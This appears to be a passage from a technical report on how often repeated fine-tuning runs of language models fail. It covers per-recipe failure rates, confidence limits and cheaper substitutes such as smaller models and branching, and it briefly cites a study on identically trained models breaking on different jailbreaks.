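In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) applied this to 2,124 fine-tuning runs. They trained nine models to detect made-up answers, using four amounts of training data, and ran each of the 36 combinations of model and data amount 59 times. The seed also determined which examples a run used, so their results include more variation than changing only the starting weights and data order would produce. They counted a run as a failure if its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was below 70%.

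Many of the failures were not apparent from average scores. One recipe for RoBERTa-large had a mean score of 88%. Most of its runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed, several with scores close to those expected from guessing. Of the 27 recipes with a mean above 70%, 15 had more than a tenth of their runs fail.

Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean was a more lenient rule when there was less evidence, though it sounds safer. Sixteen recipes passed after five runs and only 11 after all 59, because a small sample often contains no failed run and so has a small standard deviation. Choi and colleagues instead propose that developers publish the number of failures and the upper limit. In their survey of 300 published fine-tuned models, none came with a failure rate, and only three with results from more than one run.

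The upper limit on the failure rate is higher when some runs fail. DeBERTa-v3-base, another language model, failed in three of 59 runs (5%) with one recipe, but the upper limit at 90% confidence was 11%, so the team could not establish that the recipe fails less than 10% of the time. A developer in this position needs more runs and should decide how many in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good makes it more likely that they will wrongly conclude the recipe is reliable.

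The limit applies only to the recipe that produced the runs. BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on the original task, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs with the same settings on dialogue data.

### Cheaper substitutes for full runs

Doing 59 runs is practical for small models. Choi and colleagues needed less than seven minutes for BERT-base and 2.6 hours for Qwen3-14B. For a large pre-training run, even two may be too many, so researchers repeat something that takes less compute and assume that the results also apply to the large run.

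The most common substitute is a smaller model. This assumes that size does not affect the spread or the failure rate, or affects them in a known way. Outcomes do carry over to some extent. When Chen and colleagues told three language models how weaker models had behaved after fine-tuning on the same data, the AUROC of their forecasts rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Failure rates carry over less reliably. In the runs of Choi and colleagues with 500 examples, BERT-base failed in none of 59 runs, while the larger BERT-large failed in 11. RoBERTa's base version failed in 46 runs and its large version in 13. A developer who had tested only the smaller model would have underestimated the larger model's failure rate for BERT and overestimated it for RoBERTa.

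Partial reinitialisation resets some layers of a trained model to random values and then retrains the model, as in the experiment with 80 versions of Qwen2.5. The method relies on the assumptions that random effects of the original training on the kept layers don't matter, and that relearning a skill resembles learning it for the first time.

Branching copies a partly trained model and continues each copy with a different seed. Its assumption is that little of the variation arises before the copies separate. Suppose that half of the variance between full runs arises before that point and half after it. The average of r branches then has variance

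σ²(1/2 + 1/(2r))

For 20 branches this is 0.525σ², slightly worse than the 0.5σ² from two independent full runs. Branching earlier captures more of the variation but saves less computing. In the image classifiers, copies made after a fifth of training or less already ended up in the same basin, and branching that early saves at most a fifth of the computing for each extra run.

Training several copies of one pre-trained language model also understates how much outcomes vary across full training runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that safety-trained copies of one pre-trained model behave far more alike than models pre-trained separately on the same data.

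The right choice of test runs depends on which runs the developer will make. A company that keeps one pre-trained model and fine-tunes it for every customer needs to know only how much those fine-tunes vary. Branches from the pre-trained model are the kind of run it needs to predict, so the 20 branches count as 20 runs.
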